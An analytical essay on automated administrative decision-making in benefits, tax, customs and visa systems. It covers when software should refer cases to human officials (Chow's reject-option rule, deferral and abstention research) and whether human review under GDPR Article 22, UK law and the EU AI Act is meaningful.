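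Suppose an agency gives a model the same file 100 times, and it recommends payment 80 times and denial 20 times. Since the file never changed, an applicant who received one of the denials would have been denied by chance. The agency could adjust the settings to get the same answer every time, but that answer might still depend on something irrelevant, such as the applicant's spelling.

The agency can learn more by changing the file. Rewriting the letter with worse grammar should not change the result, but changing the deposit to a week's wages should. The agency can also delete the fact that the model gave as its reason. If the result stays the same and nothing else in the file supports it, the stated reason probably did not produce it.

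A model that passes such tests over many files is doing much the same as the sergeant who has to pick his most experienced men. It applies a standard that nobody can apply mechanically, and its answers depend on the relevant facts. There is little reason to call this judgment in a person but not in a machine, especially when some human officials would fail the same tests. A good model can therefore exercise discretion in Dworkin's weak sense when it decides whether the money is income.

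Deciding whether to pay anyway is different if the statute provides only that the agency "may" do so. No fact in the file determines how much a family's bereavement should count against the cost of the programme. An official has been given public authority to decide that. A model's answer would come from tendencies it acquired in training, which nobody with that authority chose. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, because the question has no correct answer. The model has no legal discretion of its own. It can carry out the agency's discretion if the agency has adopted criteria for it to apply, but otherwise its choices are unauthorised.

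On the same point, the test in Austrian law is whether a decision can be traced to the will of the authority. According to the notes to the government bill, from Parlament Österreich, the Constitutional Court accepted "computer decisions" in 1987 without requiring that each one go back to a particular person's mental process. The court required that the authority had actually caused the decision and could control how the machine made it. An Australian court, by contrast, did require a mental process in 2018.

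If a program has fixed rules, they determine every result in advance, so the head of the authority who approves the program also approves its results. The March notes from Parlament Österreich acknowledge that this reasoning is harder to apply to machine learning, where nobody may be able to predict or retrace a particular result. They call for documented tests first, and for enough information to make a well-founded forecast of what the system will do. The system should generally not keep changing how it reaches its results. If the law changes, an official has to approve the adapted version and the authority has to test it again.

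The digital rights group epicenter.works thinks this is not enough. Its open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but objects that language models work in a fundamentally different way and that the Austrian law takes too little account of this. Testing can answer part of the objection, since an authority can measure how a model behaves on thousands of similar files. Testing helps least with unusual files, which are the main reason to use a model instead of a fixed rule. The more freely a model responds to circumstances that nobody foresaw, the harder it is for the authority to show that it intended the result.

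An agency could reduce the difficulty by making the discretionary choice itself and having the model apply it. For example, it might publish a rule that money for a burial does not count against an applicant who can show that it was spent on the burial. A model could then read the letter and the undertaker's receipt and decide whether they satisfy the rule. If the money had been spent on a hospital bill, which the rule does not mention, an official would have to decide whether to pay the applicant.

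## Which cases should a system send to a human?

Software can pass the hospital-bill case to an official only if it can detect that the burial rule does not apply. An agency that automates decisions must settle in advance what will make the software hand over a case. If it hands over too few, people with unusual circumstances get wrong answers, but if it hands over too many, officials have no more time for each file than they had before.

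### Six triggers

The funeral applicant's file could reach a caseworker in six ways, and each of them misses some mistakes.

| Trigger | How the funeral case reaches an official | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the applicant is eligible | Those the software makes with confidence |
| Legal category | The law reserves decisions about gifts for officials | Gifts that the software has recorded as wages |
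| High stakes | The applicant has no other income | Small losses that affect a great many people |
| The person's request | The applicant ticks a box and explains the deposit | Those affecting people who don't know they can ask |
| Random selection | The software picks one file in a hundred by lot, including this one | Most of those in the other 99 files |
| An official's choice | A caseworker notices several burial deposits in one month and pulls similar files | Anything that no official has noticed |

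*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two possible sources of uncertainty, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar cases have turned out differently. Deposits of R2,000 may have been gifts in some old files and wages in others, and collecting more files won't help if none of them records what the money was for. A case is novel if it resembles nothing in the old files. Many common models learn only the line between eligible and ineligible cases. They can detect that a case is close to the line, but not that it is far from all the training data, so they may give a confident answer about a person unlike anyone in the records. An agency therefore needs a separate check for novel cases.

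A legal category can send a case to a human even when the answer looks certain. Finland's test of case-by-case consideration is one example. At Traficom, the country's transport and communications agency, customers can also reach an official by requesting an administrative review, which the agency never automates. That request comes after a decision, so it is review, not escalation.

A system has options besides answering immediately or sending the case to an official. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, lists several, including asking for missing information, consulting another source and calling a more capable model. It adds the cost of each step, multiplied by how often the system takes it, to the expected cost of failures. For example, if an agency refers 30 per cent of its claims and each referral costs 40, human review adds 12 to the average cost of a claim. A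 letter asking for the undertaker's receipt might settle the funeral case for much less, provided the agency keeps the claim open while it waits.

### Chow's rule

The theory of when a machine should decline to answer began with C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that recognise printed characters, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). In 1970 Chow set out the trade-off between errors and unanswered cases. Researchers call the option to decline a "reject option". The name could mislead in this context, because the machine is declining to answer, not rejecting anyone's claim.

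In the simplest version, every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and every case sent to a human carries a penalty of c. If the likeliest answer has probability q, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − q, so the system should answer only if 1 − q is no more than c. When c is 0.1, q must be at least 90 per cent. With two possible answers, the system sends a case to a human when the probability of the first lies between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. This makes sense only if c is below one half, because a random guess between two answers has an average penalty of one half.

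A benefits agency has to treat its two possible errors differently, since paying someone who is not entitled usually does less harm than leaving an entitled person without food. Let p be the probability that the applicant is eligible, G the cost of a wrong grant, D the cost of a wrong denial and R the cost of a referral. Then:

1. Granting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)G.
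2. Denying is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pD.
3. Referring costs R. For now, assume that the official always gets the case right.

The software should grant if (1 − p)G ≤ R, deny if pD ≤ R, and otherwise refer the case to a human. This means it grants when p is at least 1 − R/G and denies when p is at most R/D.

Suppose G is 200, D is 2,000 and R is 40. The software then grants at p ≥ 0.80 and denies at p ≤ 0.02. If it estimates p at 0.60 for the funeral applicant, granting has an expected cost of 80 and denying one of 1,200, so sending the case to a caseworker for 40 is the cheapest option.

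Officials make mistakes too. If their errors cost an average of 20 per referral, R rises to 60 and the limits become 0.70 and 0.03. The table shows how the limits change as referrals become even more expensive.

| Full cost of a referral | Software grants at | Software denies at |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 or more | 0.02 or less |
| 60 | 0.70 or more | 0.03 or less |
| 100 | 0.50 or more | 0.05 or less |
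| About 182 or more | About 0.09 or more | Anything lower |

In the last row, referral is never worthwhile and both conditions can hold at once, so the software chooses whichever of granting and denying has the lower expected loss. It would pay anyone with more than a 9 per cent chance of being eligible. That threshold, which might alarm a finance ministry, follows from treating a wrong denial as ten times worse than a wrong grant.

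The rule also makes poor work by officials a reason to let software turn more people away. Someone with a probability of 0.025 goes to an official when R is 40 but gets an automatic denial when R is 60. An agency that finds its reviewers making serious errors should probably try to improve the reviewing before it moves the limits.

### What a ban on automated denial assumes

Under one-sided automation, the system may grant claims on its own, but only a human may deny them. This is equivalent to making D infinite in the formula. If D rises from 2,000 to 20,000, the limit for denial falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and it approaches zero as D grows further. The limit for granting stays at 0.80 because it does not depend on D, so every claimant below 0.80 goes to an official.

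A ban on automatic denials can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose 1,000 applicants have an average 1 per cent chance of being eligible, so about 10 are eligible. If each wrong denial does 2,000 of harm, denying them all automatically does 20,000 of harm, while referring them all to a human costs 40,000. An agency that refers them anyway is acting as if each wrong denial did at least 4,000 of harm, twice its original estimate.

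But a literally unlimited D would break the rule. Officials also deny some eligible people by mistake, and if every such mistake did unlimited harm, R would be unlimited too and the software would have to grant every claim. The ban makes sense only if a denial by software is worse than the same denial by an official. There are good reasons to think it is, since an official can listen to the applicant before deciding and answer questions about the decision afterwards. But these reasons concern due process and accountability, and can't be derived from the formula.

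### Probabilities, costs and staff

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80 per cent of the applicants the software gives a 0.80 probability of being eligible are eligible. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known, which they usually are not. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later work by Fumera and others found that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off.

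In a benefits office, errors in the software's probability estimates do the most damage when the estimates are low. If the software estimates 0.80 and the true probability is 0.70, a grant costs 60 on average instead of 40. If it estimates 0.02 and the true probability is 0.10, a denial costs 200 on average, five times as much as the referral it avoided. The agency may never discover the error, because nobody reviews the software's denials unless the applicant appeals or the agency samples them.

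The agency must also agree on the costs. A finance ministry and a claimants' organisation would give very different values for D, and halving it to 1,000 doubles the limit for automatic denial to 4 per cent. Whoever sets these figures is making policy. An agency could at least publish the ratio of D to G, so that people can argue about whether missing a month's food money is ten times as bad as an overpayment or only twice as bad.

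Finally, R stays at 40 only while there are enough reviewers. If the software refers 3,000 cases a month and staff can decide only 2,000, after a year 12,000 files are waiting and the next applicant faces a six-month wait. R should include the harm caused by that delay. Under the rule, the agency should then grant more claims automatically. In practice, a manager with a backlog may be tempted to tell staff to hurry instead.

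### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule uses the same penalty R for every referral, regardless of who reads the file. Suppose the software is 80 per cent sure about two claims. The first depends on a burial custom, and local caseworkers get such cases right 95 per cent of the time. The second depends on a foreign pay slip, and they get those right only 60 per cent of the time. A confidence threshold would refer both claims or neither, although only the first is likely to benefit from a referral.

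"Learning to defer" trains the software on the official's record as well as its own. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), models trained this way adapted to the strengths and weaknesses of a simulated human decision-maker, and balanced accuracy and fairness better than models that relied only on their own confidence. The best of them were more accurate than either the decision-maker or the software alone. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) extended the idea to several experts with different knowledge and biases. Its system improved accuracy and fairness on a synthetic dataset and a content moderation dataset, but the biased experts were synthetic, so the results may not show how well it would work with real caseworkers.

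A public body would also run into legal trouble if it followed the method in every case. If the law entitles the second applicant to an official's decision, the agency cannot withhold one because its officials are bad at reading foreign pay slips, and should train them to read the pay slips instead. Choosing which official receives a file also requires care. Officials can differ as much as the Miami asylum judges did, so software with access to their records could in effect determine the outcome by choosing the official.

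### Confident mistakes about some groups

Sending uncertain cases to humans usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that doing so can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. They trained models on five datasets of images and text, accepted each model's predictions only when its confidence passed a threshold, and gradually raised the threshold.

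On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, having the model answer only the half of cases it was most confident about raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 65 to 75 per cent. Accuracy for the next group rose from 77 to 95 per cent, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

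A model can be confident and wrong when it relies on a shortcut that works for most people. Jones and colleagues give the example of software that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then confidently clears patients who have the fluid but no tube yet, although they are the ones who most need a doctor.

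A bank check could fail in the same way. If most regular-looking deposits in the old files were wages, the software may classify contributions from a burial society as wages with high confidence. An uncertainty trigger would not send these applicants to a human. Random selection or a request from the applicant might, because neither depends on the software's confidence.

The problem is smaller when a model is equally accurate for every group before it starts to abstain. Jones and colleagues trained models with this aim and found that abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The training required labels for each person's group, which a benefits agency may not have and may be forbidden to collect.

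### Do language models know when to abstain?

An agency that uses a language model needs it to detect when a file doesn't contain the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues released a widely used test of this ability, AbstentionBench, in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes its 20 datasets, which cover six reasons why a question may have no answer. The most common is that the question omits a premise it depends on, much as the bank record doesn't show what the R2,000 was for. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model cannot score well by abstaining every time.

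Abstention remained an unsolved problem for the leading models of 2025, and training a model to reason at length could make it worse, according to the summary in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, models had to answer questions about people's preferences that the given information didn't settle. They filled the gap with unstated assumptions, for example by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an answer solved the problem in some settings but not in others.

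Robots that receive instructions have a similar weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6 per cent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Larger models in the GPT 5.4 family did little better, and giving them more time to reason reduced abstention, perhaps because it helped them find a workaround. The funeral deposit is more like the ambiguous instructions than the missing objects, since it could plausibly be read as either "wages" or "gift".

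Other results are more encouraging. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B made fewer errors the more confident it was, and abstained more often when its confidence was low. It also adjusted its behavior when the instructions set a different threshold. Training may also help reasoning models abstain when a task is underspecified, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

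These findings are compatible if a model can judge how well it knows something and still fail to notice that a file lacks a necessary fact. An agency can guard against that failure with ordinary software. If eligibility depends on the source of a deposit, the form can have a field for the source, and a program can send every file with that field empty to a human, whatever the model concludes.

The agency should also be careful about using a model's stated confidence in Chow's formula. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that this confidence is not an independent estimate, because the same model produces the answer, and that it may be miscalibrated. A threshold that works on one set of questions may not work on another. If a model reports 80 per cent confidence that each claim in a group of old claims is eligible, and 65 per cent of them turn out to be, the agency should enter 0.65.

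### German tax returns

German tax law combines several of these triggers. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, reproduced in English in LawEuro's *The Fiscal Code of Germany*, allows tax offices to issue and correct tax assessments fully automatically unless there is cause for an official to handle the case personally. Taxpayers can create that cause themselves by writing in a field of the return that section 150(7) provides for, for example to explain an unusual expense.

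The entry sends the case to a human even if the software reports no uncertainty about the tax and cannot interpret the explanation. Taxpayers make it before the assessment, so it is a true request for escalation. But it helps only people who know what the field is for, and some may leave it blank to get a quick refund.

Section 88(5) covers the cases that taxpayers do not raise. Tax offices may use risk management systems to decide which returns need a closer look, if they meet four minimum conditions. Officials must fully review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. They must also review the cases the system flags, and be able to select others themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the system meets its objectives.

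An invented example shows why it matters to check random cases as well as flagged ones. A system flags 5,000 of 100,000 tax returns, and officials find errors in 2,000 of them. They still don't know how many of the other 95,000 returns have errors. If they check 1,000 of those at random and find errors in 30, the system probably passed about 2,850 returns with errors, more than the 2,000 it caught.

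The random reviews could also protect taxpayers. The Code requires officials to consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, whereas the risk systems are designed to prevent tax evasion, as Braun Binder (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. A person who forgets to claim a deduction poses no risk to revenue, so a system built to catch evasion is unlikely to flag the return.

The law keeps the details of the risk systems secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. This is sensible, because people who knew the threshold for a suspicious expense would claim just below it. But the statute does not define a "sufficient number" of random cases, and outsiders cannot judge whether the number is enough without seeing it. Braun Binder presumes that these systems use AI and considers control of them the greatest challenge if they do.

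Nothing in section 155(4) limits German tax automation to results that favour the taxpayer, so the field on the return and the random reviews matter more than they would if an official made every adverse decision.

### Finnish customs declarations

Finnish Customs comes much closer to one-sided automation. Its officials made 4 per cent of decisions in 2022, including nearly all of the unfavourable ones. When Customs does not accept a declaration, it hears the customer, and an official issues the decision. Software never imposes sanctions. Apart from the declarations that lapse when a customer does nothing, the main unfavourable decision that software may make is to reject a request to invalidate an import declaration before clearance.

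Finnish Customs applies the same principle to requests for administrative review. Since January 2024, its software has been able to grant these requests, but an official must issue any other decision. Customs also selects some cases that the software could have decided, partly at random and partly on risk criteria, to check the quality of its decisions.

Most agencies should not expect to match customs, which can automate the other 96 per cent because most declarations are acceptable. Suppose two agencies each receive 100,000 applications and let software approve applications but not deny them. If the first turns down 4 per cent of its applicants and the second 40 per cent, officials must handle at least 4,000 files at the first and at least 40,000 at the second. The second agency will be under far more pressure to let software deny the "obvious" cases, though many more people there depend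 on the safeguard of a human decision.

### Canadian visas and the slower queue

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended it to the rest of the world in January 2022. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, its tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. For routine visitor visa applications, the software approves only the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns, may overturn the eligibility finding, and makes the final decision. Complex applications go to an officer for a full review.

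The software made the eligibility assessment of routine files 87 per cent faster, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). As a check, the department sends some of the files that the software would approve to full human review.

One-sided automation is supposed to protect people the software does not approve. The objection is that it still sorts them into a slower queue with more sceptical review, without giving them a decision they can challenge. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, says in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants have no formal way to contest how the software classified them. The records they can obtain do not plainly state whether the software played a role.

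A slow decision can harm an applicant even when the final answer is yes. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's official impact assessment with posts by applicants on Reddit. The department rated the system's overall impact "moderate" and expected "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the software makes only positive findings. The applicants wrote about job offers that might expire, and one wanted her parents to visit before her baby was due. People with problems are more likely to post, so the posts don't show how common such harm is, but they do describe a harm that the assessment left out.

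Chow's rule can include the cost of waiting. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas in which the cost of referral differs by group. Suppose a referral costs 40 for an ineligible applicant but 140 for an eligible one, who loses something by waiting. With G and D unchanged, the software should now grant when the probability of eligibility reaches (200 − 40) / (200 − 40 + 140), or about 0.53, instead of 0.80. The threshold for denial hardly changes. An agency that ignores waiting will therefore refer many people whom it would do better to approve at once.

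Triage may or may not make the slower queue slower than it would otherwise have been, depending on how many officers the agency keeps. Suppose ten officers decide 1,000 files a week, and software takes over 600 of them. If all ten officers stay, the remaining 400 applicants should get a faster answer or a more careful one. If the agency keeps only three officers, who can decide 300 files a week, the queue grows by 100 every week. The agency saves money while the applicants in that queue wait longer, and the overall average processing time may still improve.

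The charge of scepticism is harder to test. According to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues examined, officers do not see the triage rules or the software's analysis. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2024) says officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse. But routine files arrive with eligibility already approved, so when a file arrives with eligibility undecided, the officer can guess that the software did not approve it.

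Even an officer who never thinks about the software may become stricter. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa, and the software correctly approves 600 of them. Of the 400 files left for the officer, 200 deserve approval, so the share of good applications the officer sees falls from four in five to half. No applicant's case is weaker than before, but the officer may come to expect problems in every file. The department says officers still approve most of the files the software refers for visitor records, which let people extend a stay. This is evidence against the idea that a referral amounts to a denial, but it doesn't show whether officers approve as many as they should.

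Immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, and some lawyers partly blame automation, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). The immigration department denies that technology is to blame and cites several other factors. The figures cannot show who is right, because they cover all kinds of immigration cases and some of the complaints concern Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays files to officers but does not sort them.

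A better test would use the routine files that the department already redirects to officers. If these looked like every other file, with eligibility undecided, officers could not tell which ones the software would have approved. If officers then refused 10 per cent of them, either the software would be too generous or the officers too strict, and a second, independent reading of the refused files could show which. The routine files would also keep officers used to seeing good applications.

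The objection is strongest when a programme has a fixed budget. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for humanitarian aid that ranks households and builds a queue for human review, under the rule that software may never reject anyone on its own. Nowak has so far trained the model only on a synthetic population. If there is money for 300 households, the family ranked 301st gets nothing, even though neither the software nor a human has rejected it. To fulfil the rule's purpose, a person would have to review the families just below the cutoff before the money runs out, and the agency would have to send a decision with reasons to each family it cannot help.

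## Does the human who receives the case really decide it?

One-sided automation depends on the official who receives the file. If she signs every denial that the software drafts, her review only makes the applicant wait longer. Whether she makes up her own mind depends not only on having the duty and the power to decide, but also on how much time she has, what she knows and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software.

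### What the official needs

The table lists five conditions for a real decision, applied to a caseworker who receives the funeral applicant's file with a draft denial attached.

| Condition | In the funeral case | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the system | She can approve the grant herself | Who has to sign an approval, and who a denial |
| The file and the reasons | She sees the deposit, the applicant's explanation and the rule that the software applied | The screen as officials see it |
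| Time | She can telephone the applicant | How long officials keep each file open |
| Competence | She knows that a bank check cannot tell a gift from a wage | Her results on test files |
| No penalty for disagreeing | An approval counts no worse than a denial in her appraisal | Targets and appraisal forms |

An agency can formally give an official the authority to decide a case but undermine it with small inconveniences. If confirming a denial takes one click but approving the claim takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, a busy official will approve fewer claims than she should. Requiring only a short reason for either decision would remove the difference.

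The case file also has to contain more information than the software used. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), advises that reviewers should be able to add relevant facts and sometimes contact the person concerned. Its example is an address field that is empty because the person lives at a protected address. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the empty field, and so may an official who sees only the same form.

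The draft also describes a recruiter who interviews a candidate and doubts their leadership, then learns that an algorithm gave the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The recruiter can't explain an impression as precisely as a score, and may accept the score even though the interview was probably better evidence. The authority published the final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

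An agency's public description of its process is weak evidence that these conditions hold. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that applies welfare rules for caseworkers in a Dutch city. The city's public register of algorithms describes the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. Eight participants from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups mapped how the system worked and found hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including people being unable to contest wrongful decisions.

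### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception is the most important for public bodies.

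If a human really decides, the case falls outside Article 22, and the agency avoids that article's extra duties, such as explaining the system's logic. This gives agencies a reason to put somebody at the end of an automated process even if that person adds nothing. European guidelines, which the Dutch authority quotes, warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture".

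The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related way of avoiding the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

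In the IBM case, the same court had ruled that preparatory steps could not be challenged. Here it declined to treat the score as only preparatory, because that would have left the woman without an explanation from anyone. The bank generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

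Public bodies can divide a decision in the same way, as when one agency scores people for fraud and another stops their benefits. The judgment is less clearly relevant to a score that an agency produces for its own staff, since the court's concern was a gap between separate organisations. The judgment also depends on a factual finding about what banks did with the score, which is why the score counted as a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

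Regulators can prove a case more easily when no human takes part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, cites the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. It would be harder to prove a case against a benefits office where someone glances at every file.

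Article 22 may change. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the European Commission has tried to replace the reading of it as a prohibition. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the member states have agreed their position on amending the GDPR, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too.

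### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Since 5 February 2026 organisations have been free to make most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

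The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what makes human involvement "meaningful". The human should review the decision while it can still be changed, and have the ability, discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits and consider the relevant data. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count either, because the designer never considers the individual. The organisation should record what the human did.

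These are demanding criteria, but the draft also narrows the word "decision". If a human sets a simple rule in advance and software only applies it, the software may not be making a decision. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts certain payment cards. An agency might make the same argument about a program that denies every claimant whose income is above a fixed limit, even though no human looked at the applicant. The draft lists approving or refusing a benefit as a significant decision, which suggests that the argument should fail, but the final guidance ought to settle this.

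The Dutch data protection authority leaves less room to argue that the system hasn't made a decision. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the government on tax and benefits software, counts any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision. The dispute is then about how serious those consequences are.

The ICO planned to publish final guidance in summer 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Ministers can decide by regulation whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement. That power could give agencies certainty, or let a government approve a weak form of review for its own departments.

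### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is mainly a design requirement. Developers must build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the systems. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

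The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* describes an agreement under which the duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The EU adopted that part of its legislative package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

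A system could have every feature in Article 14 and still leave applicants without a real human decision, because an override button is useful only if the official has time to find out whether she should press it.

### What a low override rate means

Laws on human oversight assume that people can catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued from existing research that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that nominal human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend on their merits.

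Critics often cite figures on how rarely officials override the software. From 2014 Poland used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Employment office staff could change the profile, but early official figures showed that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. The privacy group Panoptykon, which studied the programme, pointed to staff who had little time, feared their superiors' reaction or thought the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from its result in 3.2 per cent of cases.

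These low rates do not by themselves show that staff were rubber-stamping. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and three officials each review all 1,000.

| Official | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 30 files picked at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | About 58 |
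| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If 3 per cent of automated decisions are wrong, an official who finds and overrides every error has the same override rate as one who overrides 3 per cent of files at random. The random overrides are also worse than no review, since they create almost as many errors as they leave in place.

Interpreting the override rate requires knowing how often the software is wrong, and that figure is missing. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and r is the share that officials override, officials cannot have corrected more than r/e of the errors, even if every override was right. In Poland r was 0.0058. If the program had put one person in ten into the wrong profile, staff would have corrected at most 5.8 per cent of the mistakes, which would be strong evidence of poor review. If it had been wrong about one person in 170, the same override rate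 could mean that staff caught nearly all the mistakes.

Official figures may also undercount disagreement with the program. An employment adviser who thinks a profile is wrong can change answers in the questionnaire until the program produces a different profile, and no override will appear in the statistics.

The same difficulty affects the SCHUFA test. Banks followed low scores in almost all cases, but an official who studies each file independently might also agree with an accurate score almost every time. We can't tell whether the score determines the result without knowing what the official would have decided without it.

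### Do people follow software too readily?

Experiments can answer that question, because researchers control what advice people see. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They compared how closely people followed the same advice when it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

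The second study, with 904 participants, repeated that result but also found "selective adherence". Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because the childcare benefits scandal had recently exposed it in their own government. If so, the result may not last, or apply in countries without such a scandal.

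People who trust machines no more than experts can still be bad at judging whether advice is sound. For a 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the other, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

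Results from a field trial in the United States are more favourable to human judgment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, analyses the trial, which randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse, so the judge contributed something the score lacked.

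These results are compatible, because a person may add useful knowledge to a decision and still do little to filter out bad advice. An agency can rely on an official to find out what a deposit was for, since people are quite good at asking a question and listening to the answer. But if it expects her to detect from a screen that a score is biased against one group, it is expecting something the professionals in the European experiment could not do. A single official also sees too few files to notice a pattern, so someone with the statistics should look for it.

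### Fifty seconds per case

Suppose an agency refers 3,000 cases a day to six reviewers who each work seven hours. A reviewer then has about 50 seconds for each case, provided nobody takes a break, asks a colleague for help or waits for a page to load.

A reviewer can compare a date on a scanned form with the date in a database in fifty seconds, but reading a letter about a funeral, looking at three months of bank records and telephoning the applicant takes longer. If a proper review takes ten minutes, six people can complete 252 a day, and the agency needs 72 reviewers to handle all 3,000.

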